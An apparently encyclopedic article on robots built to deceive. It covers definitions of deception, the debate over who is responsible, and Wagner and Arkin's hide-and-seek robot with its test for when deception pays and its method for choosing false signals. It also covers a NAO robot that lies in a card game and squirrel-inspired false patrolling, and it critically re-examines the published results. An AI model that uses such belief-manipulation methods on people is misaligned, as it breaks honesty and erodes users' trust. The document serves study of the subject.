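# Deception by embodied social robots

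## What it means for a robot to deceive

A robot deceives when its behaviour gives a person, an animal or another machine a false impression, usually in a way that helps the robot's task or benefits the people who built or deployed it. A robot here is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Researchers have built robots that hide, feint, cheat at games, flatter and lie, some to study deception itself and some for soldiers, players or patients. The subject belongs to human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots deal with one another, and it borrows heavily from biology, game theory and philosophy.

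In *Acting Deceptively* (2011), the roboticists Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin used an early hide-and-seek experiment with two small wheeled robots to work out what a robot needs in order to deceive. Three paths with coloured markers along them led to three hiding places. The hiding robot set off as if heading for the centre, knocked over the red marker, and once past the markers turned aside to hide on the left. The seeking robot used its camera to check which markers had fallen, computed that the hider was probably in the centre, and searched there. The seeker is the "mark", the person or machine that the deceiver tries to mislead. The fallen marker is a false communication. The hider chose it by consulting a "partner model", a stored description of what the seeker can do and what it gains or loses by each choice.

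### Two definitions and four cases

Wagner and Arkin defined deception as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator", a definition they took from a 1988 paper by Bond and Robinson on how deception evolved. They wanted one that also covered the passive, unintentional deceptions found in nature. The economists Ettinger and Jehiel, by contrast, describe deception as choosing actions to manipulate beliefs and then exploit the mistaken inferences.

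Bond and Robinson's definition of deception can be broken into five steps. The deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, and the mark receives it, interprets it, and chooses its actions accordingly. The camouflage of a grasshopper coloured like moss and rock fits all five steps. The grasshopper's body produces the colours, light carries them, and a predator sees what looks like bare ground and moves on.

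Most philosophers define deception more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", is too broad, because it would mean that a white object under coloured light deceives anyone who takes it for red. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can deceive by accident. If Steffi announces a talk on "Lewis", meaning David Lewis, and Paul turns up expecting C. S. Lewis, some would say that Steffi deceived Paul. Many others would say that she only misled him, because they reserve "deceive" for intentional acts. On the traditional view, deception does not require words. Kant's example is a man who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief,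 and a knocked-over marker is the same kind of sign.

The definitions also differ over success and benefit. The traditional definition requires that someone be fooled, but not that the deceiver benefit. Bond and Robinson require only that the false communication tend to benefit the communicator, so an attempt that fools nobody can still count as deception.

A camouflaged grasshopper deceives by Bond and Robinson's definition, but by the traditional one it only misleads, because it has no intentions about anyone's beliefs.

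A malfunction meets neither definition of deception. Suppose a robot's battery gauge sticks at "full" and its owner expects it to last the afternoon. The owner has a false belief, but nobody intended it, and a stuck gauge does not tend to benefit the robot or its maker. A single lucky benefit would not be enough, because Bond and Robinson's definition covers only errors that tend to bring a benefit. If every gauge of that model erred upward and the error increased sales, their definition would start to apply even though no engineer had planned it.

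In a scripted lie, an experimenter writes a false sentence and the robot speaks it on cue. Both definitions easily cover this case if the experimenter counts as the communicator and the robot as something like a loudspeaker.

A robot that selects its own false signal is harder to classify. The hider's program predicts how each available signal would change the seeker's expected gains, then chooses the one whose predicted effect is closest to the mistake it is meant to cause. This clearly counts as deception in Bond and Robinson's sense. It counts in the traditional sense only if a stored goal and a prediction of someone else's error together amount to an intention. Philosophers who think intentions require understanding will say they do not, and results from hide-and-seek trials are unlikely to change their answer.

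The functional definition is easier to apply to robots. The philosopher John Danaher notes in *Robot Betrayal* (2020) that critics accuse robots of deceiving people about, among other things, whether they have intentions, beliefs and desires, so a definition that presupposes an answer is awkward to apply. Read strictly, however, the functional definition leaves out deception for the deceived person's own good, such as a rescue robot calming a panicking victim with a falsehood, a use Wagner and Arkin themselves propose. The simplest fix is to count success at the robot's task as a benefit to the robot.

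### Whose deception is it?

In *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a systematic review of 16 experiments on human-robot interaction (HRI), Esposito, Rossi and Rossi hold that a robot cannot technically deceive. In their view, it can only be an instrument of deception, and its developers are wholly responsible for the consequences.

In *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, Sætra (2021) compares a deceptive robot to an advanced costume that its designer wears at a masquerade. Sætra argues that a robot cannot own its actions, so some human is always their author, whether the producer, the distributor or the owner who put the robot to work. Complexity may hide who that is, but even if nobody can foresee what a machine will do, somebody designed it to be unpredictable and is answerable for the results.

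This is a strong account of responsibility but a weaker description of what happened between the two robots, because a costume does not select anything. Wagner and Arkin wrote the hider's procedure and gave it its goal, but the hider recorded on practice runs which markers fell on which route, picked its hiding place at random, and used its records to compute which pattern would mislead. An engineer who walked in afterwards and trusted the markers would also have gone to the wrong place.

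Wagner and Arkin also discuss an experiment in which Floreano and colleagues let the signalling behaviour of robots evolve over simulated generations and on real machines. When the colonies were genetically mixed and selection favoured individuals over colonies, the robots came to signal that they were near food when they were not. The researchers had set these conditions, but nobody had programmed the robots to send false signals.

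By Danaher's definition, a robot deceives when its use of a signal violates the expectations people normally attach to such signals and serves an ulterior end of either the robot or a third party. Danaher accepts talk of a robot's goals, since even a simple algorithm works towards an output, but it matters more whose goals they really are.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what "deceive" means. One can say that the hider deceived the seeker, meaning that the hider's computation explains the seeker's mistake, and still hold only Wagner and Arkin responsible. Esposito, Rossi and colleagues come close to this position in *RoboLeaks*, where they write that robots cannot deceive "in the human sense" but that people can program them to mislead. They also note that people who play a game with a deceptive robot tend to attribute to it a will of its own, such as a desire to win.

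### Theory of mind, and what can pass for it

A deceiver who plans ahead has to anticipate what someone else will wrongly conclude. This relies on what psychologists call theory of mind, which Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, defines as the capacity to explain, predict and justify others' behaviour by ascribing goals, intentions, beliefs or desires to them.

The classic test is the false-belief task that Wimmer and Perner published in 1983. A child watches one character put chocolate in a cupboard and leave the room. A second character then moves the chocolate to a drawer, and the child is asked where the first character will look for it on returning. To answer "the cupboard", the child has to predict what the character will do from a belief the child knows is wrong. In deception by design, the deceiver reasons in reverse, working out which false belief would produce the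 desired action and then arranging the evidence for it.

Roboticists began working seriously on theory of mind with a 2002 paper by Scassellati about a humanoid robot. Discussions of deceptive robots often invoke the concept, and they can easily confuse three quite different situations.

In the hide-and-seek experiment, the hiding robot has a simple model of the seeker. It consists of the seeker's three possible actions, a payoff for each, and a table of probabilities linking fallen markers to hiding places. Still, the hider attributes a belief to the seeker and uses it to predict the seeker's behaviour, which is theory of mind about a single question. Wagner and Arkin's central thesis is that a deceiver needs this kind of specific knowledge. For example, colour camouflage does not work against a machine that sees in infrared.

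Some deception by robots depends on what the person believes about the robot. People who see two eyes on a robot's face assume that it sees with them and that it stops looking when the eyes turn away. A designer can exploit these assumptions even if the robot has no representation of the person.

Sometimes neither the deceiver nor the deceived models the other. Wagner and Arkin allow that a deceiver's knowledge can be tacit, as with a grasshopper whose colouring suits its predators' eyesight even though it knows nothing about them. Robots can affect people in a similar way, through habits of perception. Danaher cites Damiano and Dumouchel, who argue that humanlike cues trigger emotional reactions directly, without first creating a false belief. If they are right, these reactions do not result from deception in the traditional sense, which requires a false belief.

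A successful deception is poor evidence that a robot has a theory of mind. A better test is to change what the target can sense. Suppose a hiding robot knocks over markers to leave a false trail, and the seeker then loses its camera but keeps its microphone. The hider is using a model of its opponent if it switches to a misleading noise, but is repeating a trick if it keeps knocking over markers.

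Jung doubts that mind-reading is the right foundation for social robots. People say "thank you" because the situation calls for it, and researchers have built driving systems that handle traffic by modelling the interaction between cars, without inferring what each driver intends. Jung argues that a gesture has only a potential meaning until somebody responds to it. This fits the last three of Wagner and Arkin's five steps fairly well, since a fallen marker misleads nobody until a seeker treats it as a trail. But Jung does not propose discarding theory of mind, and planned deception seems to need it more than most activities do.

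### Ways of sorting the cases

Roboticists borrowed their basic division from the deception theorists Bell and Whaley, who distinguished hiding what is true from showing what is false. A deceiver can hide something by masking it so that nobody sees it, repackaging it as something else, or dazzling (obscuring it through confusion). A deceiver can show something false by mimicking (making one thing imitate another), inventing an alternative reality, or decoying (drawing attention elsewhere). Real cases often combine these methods. For example, the hide-and-seek robot masks itself on the left and leaves a decoy in the centre.

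Shim (2013), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI*, worked with Arkin on a scheme specific to robots. It has three dimensions:

| Dimension | One value | The other value |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the mark? | A human | A non-human, such as another robot |
| Who benefits? | The deceiver (self-oriented) | Someone else, often the mark (other-oriented) |
| By what means? | The robot's body | The robot's behaviour |

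Three dimensions with two values each give eight types of deception. The hide-and-seek robot deceives a non-human, for its own benefit, through its behaviour. A rescue robot that calms a victim with a falsehood deceives a human, for the victim's benefit, also through its behaviour. A robot painted to match the terrain so that soldiers overlook it deceives humans, for its own benefit, through its body.

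The middle dimension is the weakest. When a shop robot flatters customers into buying, the shop benefits, not the robot. Danaher recommends asking whose motives the robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano woos Roxane with letters that another man signs.

Danaher classifies robot deception by what the false signal is about. External-state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a diagnostic robot misleads a patient about their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment. In superficial-state deception, the robot displays a capacity or inner state that it lacks, for example by whimpering as if in pain when it feels none. In hidden-state deception, the robot conceals a capacity or state that it does have. Danaher's example, which comes from Kaminski and colleagues, is a robot that turns its eyes away from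 someone while a concealed camera keeps recording. Rosero et al. (2024) found that people attribute this last kind more to the designers than to the robot, which is close to Sætra's view.

The hide-and-seek robot fits this scheme awkwardly. The fallen marker indicates a false position in the world, so the deception seems external. But anyone who had watched the robot set off towards the centre would have thought it had an intention it did not have, and a false show of intention belongs under superficial states.

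Danaher thinks that superficial-state deception is usually not deception. He argues that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's feelings, so a complete and consistent display gives people good grounds to take it as genuine. He regards hidden-state deception as a form of betrayal.

Sætra rejects the contrast between deception about a robot's superficial states and deception about its hidden ones. People infer hidden states from superficial ones, so the two are connected, and deception about either can be a betrayal. He judges deception by its effect on the person deceived, so he also classifies it by that effect. In full deception, a person believes that the robot is something other than a machine, such as a human or an animal. In partial deception, the person knows that it is a machine but unconsciously reacts as if it were alive. A poster of a pair of eyes can have a comparable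 effect, making people behave a little better.

In their review, Esposito and colleagues side with Sætra and merge Danaher's last two types into a single class of deception about the robot's own state. Danaher's text contains a partial answer, because a robot can hide a capacity without faking one, or the reverse. A robot with working eyes can look away while filming through another camera, and a robot with dummy eyes can seem to look at a person while seeing nothing. Anyone who builds or inspects robots can therefore tell the two types apart. This is a weaker response to Sætra's objection, because in both cases the person in front of the robot can judge only by its surface.

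## The hide-and-seek robot: deciding when and how to deceive

The robot that knocked over a red marker and then turned aside to hide on the left ran two procedures. One tested whether the situation made deception worthwhile, and the other chose the false signal. Wagner and Arkin built both around an imagined military base that attackers are about to overrun, where a valuable robot has to hide so that they cannot capture its hardware and information. They intended the robot to deceive only occasionally, so it needed a way to recognise when to do so.

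### When deception pays

Both procedures work on an outcome matrix, a table of each party's payoff for every combination of their actions. Game theorists use the same table, but Wagner and Arkin interpret it using interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Kelley and Thibaut developed to explain how people respond to the rewards and costs of a situation. Game theory usually assumes that both players maximise their own payoff and know the whole table, but Wagner (2009) points out in *Creating and Using Matrix Representations of Social Interaction* that interdependence theory makes neither assumption.

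*Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction* (Wagner and Arkin, 2008) gives the example of a toxic spill where a person and a robot each choose between rescuing victims and cleaning up hazards. In some spills the two jobs are independent, and neither party's payoff depends on the other's choice. In others, someone has to clean the victims before anyone can move them, and a party that works alone achieves nothing.

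The theory describes every such table along four dimensions, and the deception test uses two of them. Interdependence runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a party's payoff depends on what the other does. Correspondence runs from −1, where one side's gain is the other's loss, to +1, where the two gain and lose together.

Wagner and Arkin derive the test from the two parts of Bond and Robinson's definition, falsehood and benefit. If the two parties wanted the same thing, the truth would serve both, so a false message implies conflict. The deceiver can benefit only if the mark's choice affects the deceiver's payoff. Deception is therefore warranted when correspondence is below −0.33 and interdependence is above 0.49.

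The calculation starts with three numbers for each player in a two-by-two table. O ("own") is the average change in a player's payoff when that player switches from defecting to cooperating. P ("partner") is the average change when the other player makes the same switch. J ("joint") captures what depends on the combination: add the player's payoffs for the two cells where the choices match, subtract the payoffs for the two cells where they differ, and halve the result. Then, with subscripts for the two players:

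Interdependence = (P² + J²) / (O² + P² + J²)

Correspondence = 2(O₁P₂ + O₂P₁ + J₁J₂) / (O₁² + P₁² + J₁² + O₂² + P₂² + J₂²)

The product O₁P₂ is the effect of player 1's choice on player 1 multiplied by its effect on player 2. It is negative when an action that helps one player hurts the other.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 8, mutual defection gives each 4, and a lone defector gets 12 while the cooperator gets nothing. A player gets 4 on average by cooperating and 8 by defecting, so O is −4. A player gets 10 on average when the partner cooperates and 2 when the partner defects, so P is 8. J is zero. Interdependence is 64/80, or 0.8, and correspondence is 2(−32 − 32)/160, or −0.8. Both values meet their thresholds, so the situation warrants deception.

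Wagner and Arkin ran five standard situations through the test. In the table below, the middle payoff column gives the lone defector's payoff first.

| Situation | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Interdependence | Correspondence | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 12, 12 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competitive | 6, 6 | 12, 0 | 6, 6 | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
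| Trust | 12, 12 | 8, 0 | 4, 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8, 8 | 12, 0 | 4, 4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken | 8, 8 | 12, 4 | 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes/No |

Most of these verdicts match common sense, since teammates seldom deceive each other and poker players routinely do. But the thresholds are adjustable constants, and the Competitive situation passes by only 0.01. Wagner and Arkin had earlier set the interdependence threshold at 0.66, which would have excluded this situation, yet they still listed it as warranting deception.

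Trust and Chicken have identical coordinates but different verdicts. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The Chicken table fails the stated rule because 0.2 is well above −0.33. Wagner and Arkin call it a borderline case that depends on the values, and say that deception becomes warranted if the risky action has a much higher payoff than the safe one. But under their formulas, with the other payoffs unchanged, the reward for driving on while the other swerves would have to rise from 12 to about 135.

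The two games coincide because the formulas drop the sign of the joint term, J. J is +4 in Trust, where matching choices bring higher payoffs, and −4 in Chicken, where differing choices do. The formulas either square J or multiply one player's J by the other's, so both games give the same result. This is a gap in the test, because a Chicken player can benefit from lying. A driver who convinces the other that the steering wheel has come off can expect the other to swerve. Correspondence measures how far two parties' interests conflict across the whole table, rather than whether one of them would gain by planting a false belief.

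"Warranted" here means that deception may benefit the robot, and only if it has a suitable false signal available. It doesn't mean that deception is ethical. The test would also reject a rescue robot's use of a falsehood to calm a panicking victim. The robot and the victim share the goal of getting the victim out alive, so their payoffs correspond unless the robot's table records a narrower conflict, such as the victim's refusal to move.

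To evaluate the test, Wagner and Arkin filled 1,000 outcome matrices with random numbers and had two simulated agents, a deceiver and a mark, choose actions from them. When a matrix passed the test, the deceiver gave the mark a false version, and the mark based its choice on that. The test selected 19.1% of the matrices. Over all 1,000, the deceiver earned significantly more than an agent that never deceived (p < 0.01), and it still did so when the mark believed the false matrix only 80% of the time.

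The whole gain came from those 191 matrices. This shows that deception can benefit the agent when it works, which is close to true by construction, since the agent could change what its opponent believed about the game. It does not show that the test picks the right occasions, because Wagner and Arkin compared the test only with complete honesty. They would also have needed to compare it with an agent that deceived in 191 matrices chosen at random, or in all 1,000. They acknowledge that only experiments with people could establish whether the test selects the situations in which people deceive.

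### Choosing the false signal

Once a situation passes the test, the robot consults its partner model. In Wagner's design, this model contains the partner's identifying features, actions and payoffs. It has no entry for beliefs, though Wagner notes that a designer could add one. When the robot meets a stranger, it picks the stored model whose features match best. Its first stored model is of itself, so it initially assumes that others share its preferences. After each encounter, it compares the partner's action and payoff with its prediction and corrects the model. Robots that cooperate with people can also use such models.

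In the hide-and-seek experiments, Wagner and Arkin supplied the starting model directly. If the seeker found the hider, the seeker received +10 and the hider −10. If the seeker failed, the signs were reversed.

The hider then uses two versions of the outcome matrix. The true matrix holds the payoffs that would follow if the hider sent no false signal. The induced matrix holds the payoffs the hider tries to make the seeker believe. To build it, the hider finds the seeker's action that would hurt the hider most, subtracts a constant from the seeker's payoff for that action, and adds a second constant to the seeker's payoff for every other action.

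With two corridors, a hider on the left and both constants at 20, the seeker's side of the table changes like this:

| Seeker's action | True payoff | Change | Induced payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search left | +10 | −20 | −10 |
| Search right | −10 | +20 | +10 |

A seeker who believed the induced payoffs would search the right-hand corridor. The constants must be large enough to make searching right look better than searching left. If both were 5, searching left would still look better, at +5 against −5, and if both were 10, the two corridors would tie. Very large constants don't work either, because none of the hider's available signals could make the seeker believe the resulting payoffs.

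The induced matrix is only a target, and the hider picks the false signal whose predicted matrix is closest to it. Wagner and Arkin first measured closeness entry by entry, but this counted differences that would not change the seeker's choice, so they switched to comparing the average payoff of each of the seeker's actions.

For the prediction, they used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which things cause which, with probabilities attached. The hider's location causes the evidence, and the network calculates the probability of each location from that evidence. In one simulated example, a heat signature, a sound and a set of tracks all point to the right-hand corridor. The network then gives a probability of 0.931 for the right and 0.0345 for each of the other two. These figures follow if each clue makes its corridor three times as likely as either alternative, since three clues together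 give odds of 27 to 1 to 1. The hider multiplies the seeker's payoffs by these probabilities, which gives the seeker an expected payoff of 9.3 for searching on the right and 0.3 for searching on the left.

The physical robots learned their probabilities from practice runs, ten by each robot to each hiding place. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the blue, red and green markers fell, in that order:

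| Destination | Hider's practice runs | Seeker's practice runs |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0.7, 0.1, 0 |
| Centre | 0, 1.0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Right | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.2 |

Suppose that only the red marker is down. For each destination, the robot multiplies the chance that blue stayed up, the chance that red fell and the chance that green stayed up. The seeker's figures give:

- left: 0.3 × 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.03
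- centre: 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- right: 1.0 × 0 × 0.8 = 0

The total is 0.48. Dividing each product by it gives probabilities of 0.06 for the left, 0.94 for the centre and 0 for the right, so the seeker searches the centre.

Wagner and Arkin print these three numbers but present them as the hider's expectation. From the hider's own records, the products are 0.10, 1.00 and 0.072, so the probabilities are 0.09, 0.85 and 0.06. The mix-up did no harm, because both sets of figures favour the centre. In the experiment, the hider chose its false signals based on its own practice runs and never saw the seeker's records. It predicted that the seeker would read a fallen marker the same way it would. That worked because the two robots were the same model and had practised on the same course.

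### Simulated and real games

Wagner and Arkin first tested the method in simulation, to see whether a hider deceives better when it knows more about the seeker. The seeker could have any combination of infrared sensor, microphone and camera, or none of them, which made eight types. The hider could plant a false heat signature, a false sound or false tracks. Before each game, the hider asked the seeker zero to three questions, such as whether it had an infrared sensor, and the seeker always answered truthfully.

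The hider escaped in 78% of games when it asked nothing and in 95% when it asked all three questions. The confidence intervals were ±5 and ±3 percentage points, so the difference is clear. Wagner and Arkin report thirty runs for each number of questions, but thirty runs cannot produce 78% or intervals that narrow. Thirty runs with each of the eight seeker types would be consistent with both the percentage and the intervals.

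A seeker that searches at random misses the hider two times in three, so even the uninformed hider did better than chance. Much of the improvement follows from the design, however. If a seeker always follows a false signal it can detect and otherwise guesses, a hider that picks one kind of signal at random has a 50% chance of sending one the seeker can detect, and will escape in about 83% of games. A fully informed hider will fool seven of the eight types every time and escape the sensorless one two times in three, for an overall escape rate of about 96%. The measured results are close to both figures. The simulation confirms that the program used the answers correctly, but the design made any other result unlikely.

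Oddly, seekers with sensors were easier to fool than the seeker with none, which the hider escaped in about 66% of games. The seekers did not allow for false clues, so each added sensor gave the hider another way to mislead them. A real searcher with several senses could cross-check them and question why there were tracks in the centre corridor but no heat.

For the physical test, Wagner and Arkin used two Rovio robots, each with a webcam on an extendable neck. The hider won 15 of 20 trials, or 75%. Georgia Tech's September 2010 press release, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, reports that figure but doesn't mention that a random search would succeed one time in three. The result is weak against that baseline. If the seeker had ignored the markers and picked a path at random, the hider would still have won about 13 of 20 trials on average, and would have won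 15 or more with a probability of about 0.30.

The hider knocked over the wrong markers in 7 of the 20 trials, and all five of its losses were among those seven. In the other 13, it produced the signal it intended, and the seeker went to the wrong place every time. The probability of a random search missing 13 times in a row is about 0.005.

So the false trail worked when the hider laid it correctly, and the five losses came from driving errors. In two of them, the hider tried to knock over the red marker and missed every marker. When all the markers are standing, the seeker's records give a probability of 0.53 that the hider is on the right, so it had presumably gone there. In the other three, the hider bumped into a marker that gave away its real position. The seeker found the hider in five of the seven botched trials, compared with two or three expected from a random search, so botching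 the deception was worse than not attempting it.

A random search may also be too harsh a comparison, because any hider on this course was likely to disturb the markers, and one that drove straight to its hiding place would have left a true trail. Based on the two sets of practice runs, and assuming that the markers fall independently, the seeker would have found such a hider about 87% of the time. Compared with that, escaping in 75% of trials is a large improvement. The benefit over twenty trials looks small only when the false trail is compared with leaving no trail at all.

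Wagner and Arkin ran no control algorithm in either version of the game because they reasoned that beating one might show only that it was weak. That concern is fair, but a few trials with an honest hider would have shown how much the false trail helped on the real course.

### How far the results support a link to theory of mind

Wagner and Arkin conclude that their results "conceptually and empirically" link theory of mind to the use and success of deception. Georgia Tech's *Deceptive Robots Hint at Machine Self-Awareness* (2010), a short notice of coverage in *New Scientist*, goes further and credits them with proving that robots "can learn and reason about another entity".

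The narrower claim has some merit, because the simulated hider adapted its signal to what the seeker could sense. Keeping track of what another party can perceive is part of theory of mind on most accounts. But the experiment varied only the hider's knowledge of the seeker's hardware. A three-line program could do the same job: plant heat if the seeker has an infrared sensor, make a noise if it has a microphone, and leave tracks if it has a camera. The experiment shows that this information is useful, but not that a deceiver needs to represent anyone's beliefs to use it.

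The seeker also made the hider's task easier in two ways. It truthfully told the hider which sensors it had, which an enemy soldier would not do, though Wagner and Arkin suggest that a later robot might spot a camera or microphone for itself. The seeker also did not learn between games, so after ten losses it relied on the markers as much as it had in the first game. This was reasonable for an early study, because Wagner and Arkin wanted to avoid a contest between learning algorithms, but it meant the experiment did not test whether the hider could keep deceiving a seeker that learned from its losses.

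Most importantly, the seeker had no model of the hider as a possible deceiver. A seeker that knew the trail was always false could have ruled out the path it pointed to and picked one of the other two. The hider would then have escaped in 50% of trials, compared with 67% if it had left no trail, so even a perfectly executed false trail would have helped the seeker.

Wagner and Arkin were aware of the problem and describe the regress in which the deceiver knows the muddy tracks are fake, the mark knows that the deceiver knows, and so on. Their hider stops at the first step. It predicts what the seeker will conclude from the evidence but does not model what the seeker thinks the hider is trying to do.

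*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) studies games in which some players secretly belong to an opposing side and lose their advantage if their moves reveal it. Suppose a "red" player can see an important piece, the general, and considers a move that only someone who knew its position would make. The move gives red away if "blue" knows that red can see the general, but it may be safe if blue does not. The deceiver therefore has to model what others believe about its own knowledge. The software agents in this work stop at that second level of reasoning because earlier research had found that deeper levels bring little extra benefit. The hide-and-seek robot did not reach the second level, which these findings suggest is important for deception.

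*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a later hide-and-seek game in which the seeker has more to do. The players are TurtleBots, small wheeled research robots. The seeker knows which strategies a hider might follow and has to infer from partial views which one it is facing. A person drove the hider using only its forward camera and a map, so human eyesight gave no advantage. That person was one of the researchers, so the study doesn't show how an ordinary player would behave.

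Wagner and Arkin's experiments did not involve deceiving people. According to the Georgia Tech release, the results nevertheless also apply to human-robot interaction because the researchers had studied deception "from a general perspective". A general definition is a reason to study how people respond, but it is not evidence of how they do. A human seeker might have followed the fallen marker, or might have seen the hider change course and not been fooled. The Office of Naval Research funded the work, and Arkin's laboratory later worked on Navy-funded robots modelled on squirrels and birds.

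### From false trails to spoken lies

Wagner later extended the framework from trails to speech in *Lies and Deception*, where he defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows is false. He keeps Bond and Robinson's definition of deception, so lies and deception only partly overlap. A bluff in a card game is both a lie and a deception. Camouflage is deception but not a lie, because it states nothing. A white lie does not benefit the liar, so under this definition it is not deception.

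Wagner's main idea is that different kinds of lie correspond to different outcome matrices. A polite lie belongs to a cooperative situation, where both people gain if the listener believes it. A white lie belongs to a situation where the liar's payoff does not depend on the listener. A bluff belongs to a competitive situation, where the bluffer has to consider that the other player may call it.

He tried this with NAO, a small humanoid robot, and a deck of cards. The robot looked at a card, a person guessed whether it was red or black, and the robot announced whether the guess was right without having to show the card. In the cooperative version, both sides scored 10 points if the person believed the guess was right and lost 10 otherwise. In the competitive version, the robot scored when the person believed the guess was wrong.

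The robot was also either egoistic, maximising its own points, or altruistic, replacing its own payoffs with the person's and maximising those. In the competitive game, the egoistic robot lied whenever the guess was right and never when it was wrong, and the altruistic robot did the reverse. In the cooperative game, both lied whenever the guess was wrong, because a happy player earned points for everyone.

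When interests align, selfish and kind liars tell the same lies, so neither a human nor a robot can infer the motive from the lie. Wagner suggests that a therapy robot whose patient keeps making excuses might need to create some conflict of interest to find out why.

The card game is a weak test of the theory. The robot followed its payoff rule in every round, as any program would, and the person's guesses were decided by a coin flip. One line of the published scores also contradicts the rules. In the competitive game with an altruistic robot, the person always ended up believing that the guess was right and should have gained 10 points a round while the robot lost 10, but the table shows the opposite. Still, the robot lied without having any concept of a lie. It had two possible announcements with a payoff for each, and it chose the false one whenever that payoff was higher. Wagner points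 this out himself, and it is also true of the hide-and-seek robot.

In a second version, the person could challenge the robot's announcement, and a robot caught lying lost 20 points. People in orange prisoners' uniforms challenged 80% of the time and people in green doctors' uniforms 20% of the time. Wagner compared three robots. The first learned about each player and generalised from the colour of the uniform, the second learned about each player but did not generalise, and the third did neither and assumed even odds of a challenge. Each robot played 24 rounds, and the person guessed correctly in every round so that the robot always had a reason to lie.

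| Robot | Lies to likely challengers | Lies to unlikely challengers | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and generalised | 25% | 92% | −160 |
| Learned about each player only | 50% | 92% | −220 |
| Did neither | 100% | 100% | −240 |

The robot that generalised became more selective about whom it lied to and lost the fewest points. With 12 rounds for each uniform, the first column comes to 3, 6 and 12 lies, so the scores depend on only a few decisions. Real people sat across from the robot, but Wagner had drawn their challenges at random in advance, so no player had to judge whether it was lying. The robot learned how often each uniform went with a challenge.

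## Squirrels, birds and military robots

The hide-and-seek robot worked out its false trail from a table of payoffs and a record of which markers fell. The next deceptive robot from Arkin's laboratory used neither. In *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot* (2012), Shim and Arkin took their method from squirrels, which hide food and must keep thieves from finding it. They had in mind a military robot that guards supplies and leads an enemy away from them.

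### A robot that patrols empty caches

Eastern grey squirrels bury nuts one at a time over ranges of up to seven acres, which is too much ground for one animal to watch. *Baffling the Bandits* (Newman, 2008) cites estimates that some squirrels lose as much as a quarter of their stored food to others of their species. The biologist Michael Steele noticed one defence when his students had trouble finding seeds they had just watched squirrels bury. A squirrel would sometimes dig a hole and cover it again while keeping the nut in its teeth. When squirrels did this, people found the acorns only one time in ten, and a successful search took more than twice as long as usual. Northern Woodlands' *Sneaky Squirrels* reports that squirrels tended to turn to such tricks after people had raided their caches.

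Shim and Arkin, citing Steele's research, describe squirrels that patrol their caches and visit empty ones instead when a rival is near. According to Newman and Northern Woodlands, however, the deception happens during burial. The robot copies the patrol, so it is safer to regard it as inspired by squirrels than as a model of what they do. Shim and Arkin had no data on how squirrels choose among empty sites, so they gave each site an equal probability.

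The robot's program is a finite-state machine, a set of behaviours with rules for switching between them. The robot first wanders about, picks up anything marked yellow, and carries it to one of several caches. Once any cache holds enough, it starts to patrol, choosing its next stop according to how much food is there:

Probability of going from cache i to cache j = (items at j) / (items at all caches except i)

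When the robot arrives at a cache, it waits one second for each item there. In Shim and Arkin's example, one cache holds ten items and two others hold one each. The robot goes from either small cache to the large one with a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. Over a long patrol, it would make nearly half its stops at the large cache and spend about 90% of its waiting time there, so anyone who timed the stops could tell where most of the food was.

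The competitor, a second robot, wanders until it sees the squirrel robot and then times how long the squirrel robot stays in one place. If the stay exceeds a threshold, the competitor goes to that spot to steal. Otherwise it goes back to wandering.

When the squirrel robot detects the competitor, it switches to false patrolling. It drives from one empty site to another and waits at each as though checking on food. Once it can no longer see the competitor, it returns to the real caches.

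Shim and Arkin measured how long the competitor took to find a real cache and begin stealing. The competitor took 10.4 minutes on average in 30 simulated runs with false patrolling, and 7.69 minutes in 30 runs without it. The standard deviation was about three minutes in both conditions, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0009). False patrolling therefore delayed stealing by about 2.7 minutes, or 35%. IEEE Spectrum quoted these averages just after describing the work as done on "a small mobile robot", but they come from the simulation.

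It is less clear what caused the delay. The robot without deception kept visiting its real caches in full view of the thief. Shim and Arkin did not test a robot that stopped patrolling and parked in a corner, which would also have stopped revealing the caches. Without that comparison, the 2.7-minute delay could have come from hiding the truth, from showing something false, or from both. An honest patrol with shorter stops might have worked even better, since the thief recognised a cache only by the length of the stay.

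### The trial on real robots

Two years later, in *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior* (2014), Shim and Arkin moved the program onto two wheeled Pioneer research robots and left out the food gathering. Two blue baskets represented the real caches, and the squirrel robot also had three empty sites to visit. It had a 360-degree camera and recognised the competitor by an orange ball mounted on top of it.

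In a first test, an experimenter drove the competitor by remote control, and the squirrel robot duly changed its patrol. This confirmed that the switch worked on a physical machine, but the competitor was in no position to be fooled. In the second test the competitor ran its own program, with a threshold of three seconds. Shim and Arkin set time limits from one to ten minutes and counted how often, in five runs at each limit, it found a real cache:

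| Time limit (minutes) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts with deception | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 at each limit |
| Thefts without deception | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 at each limit |

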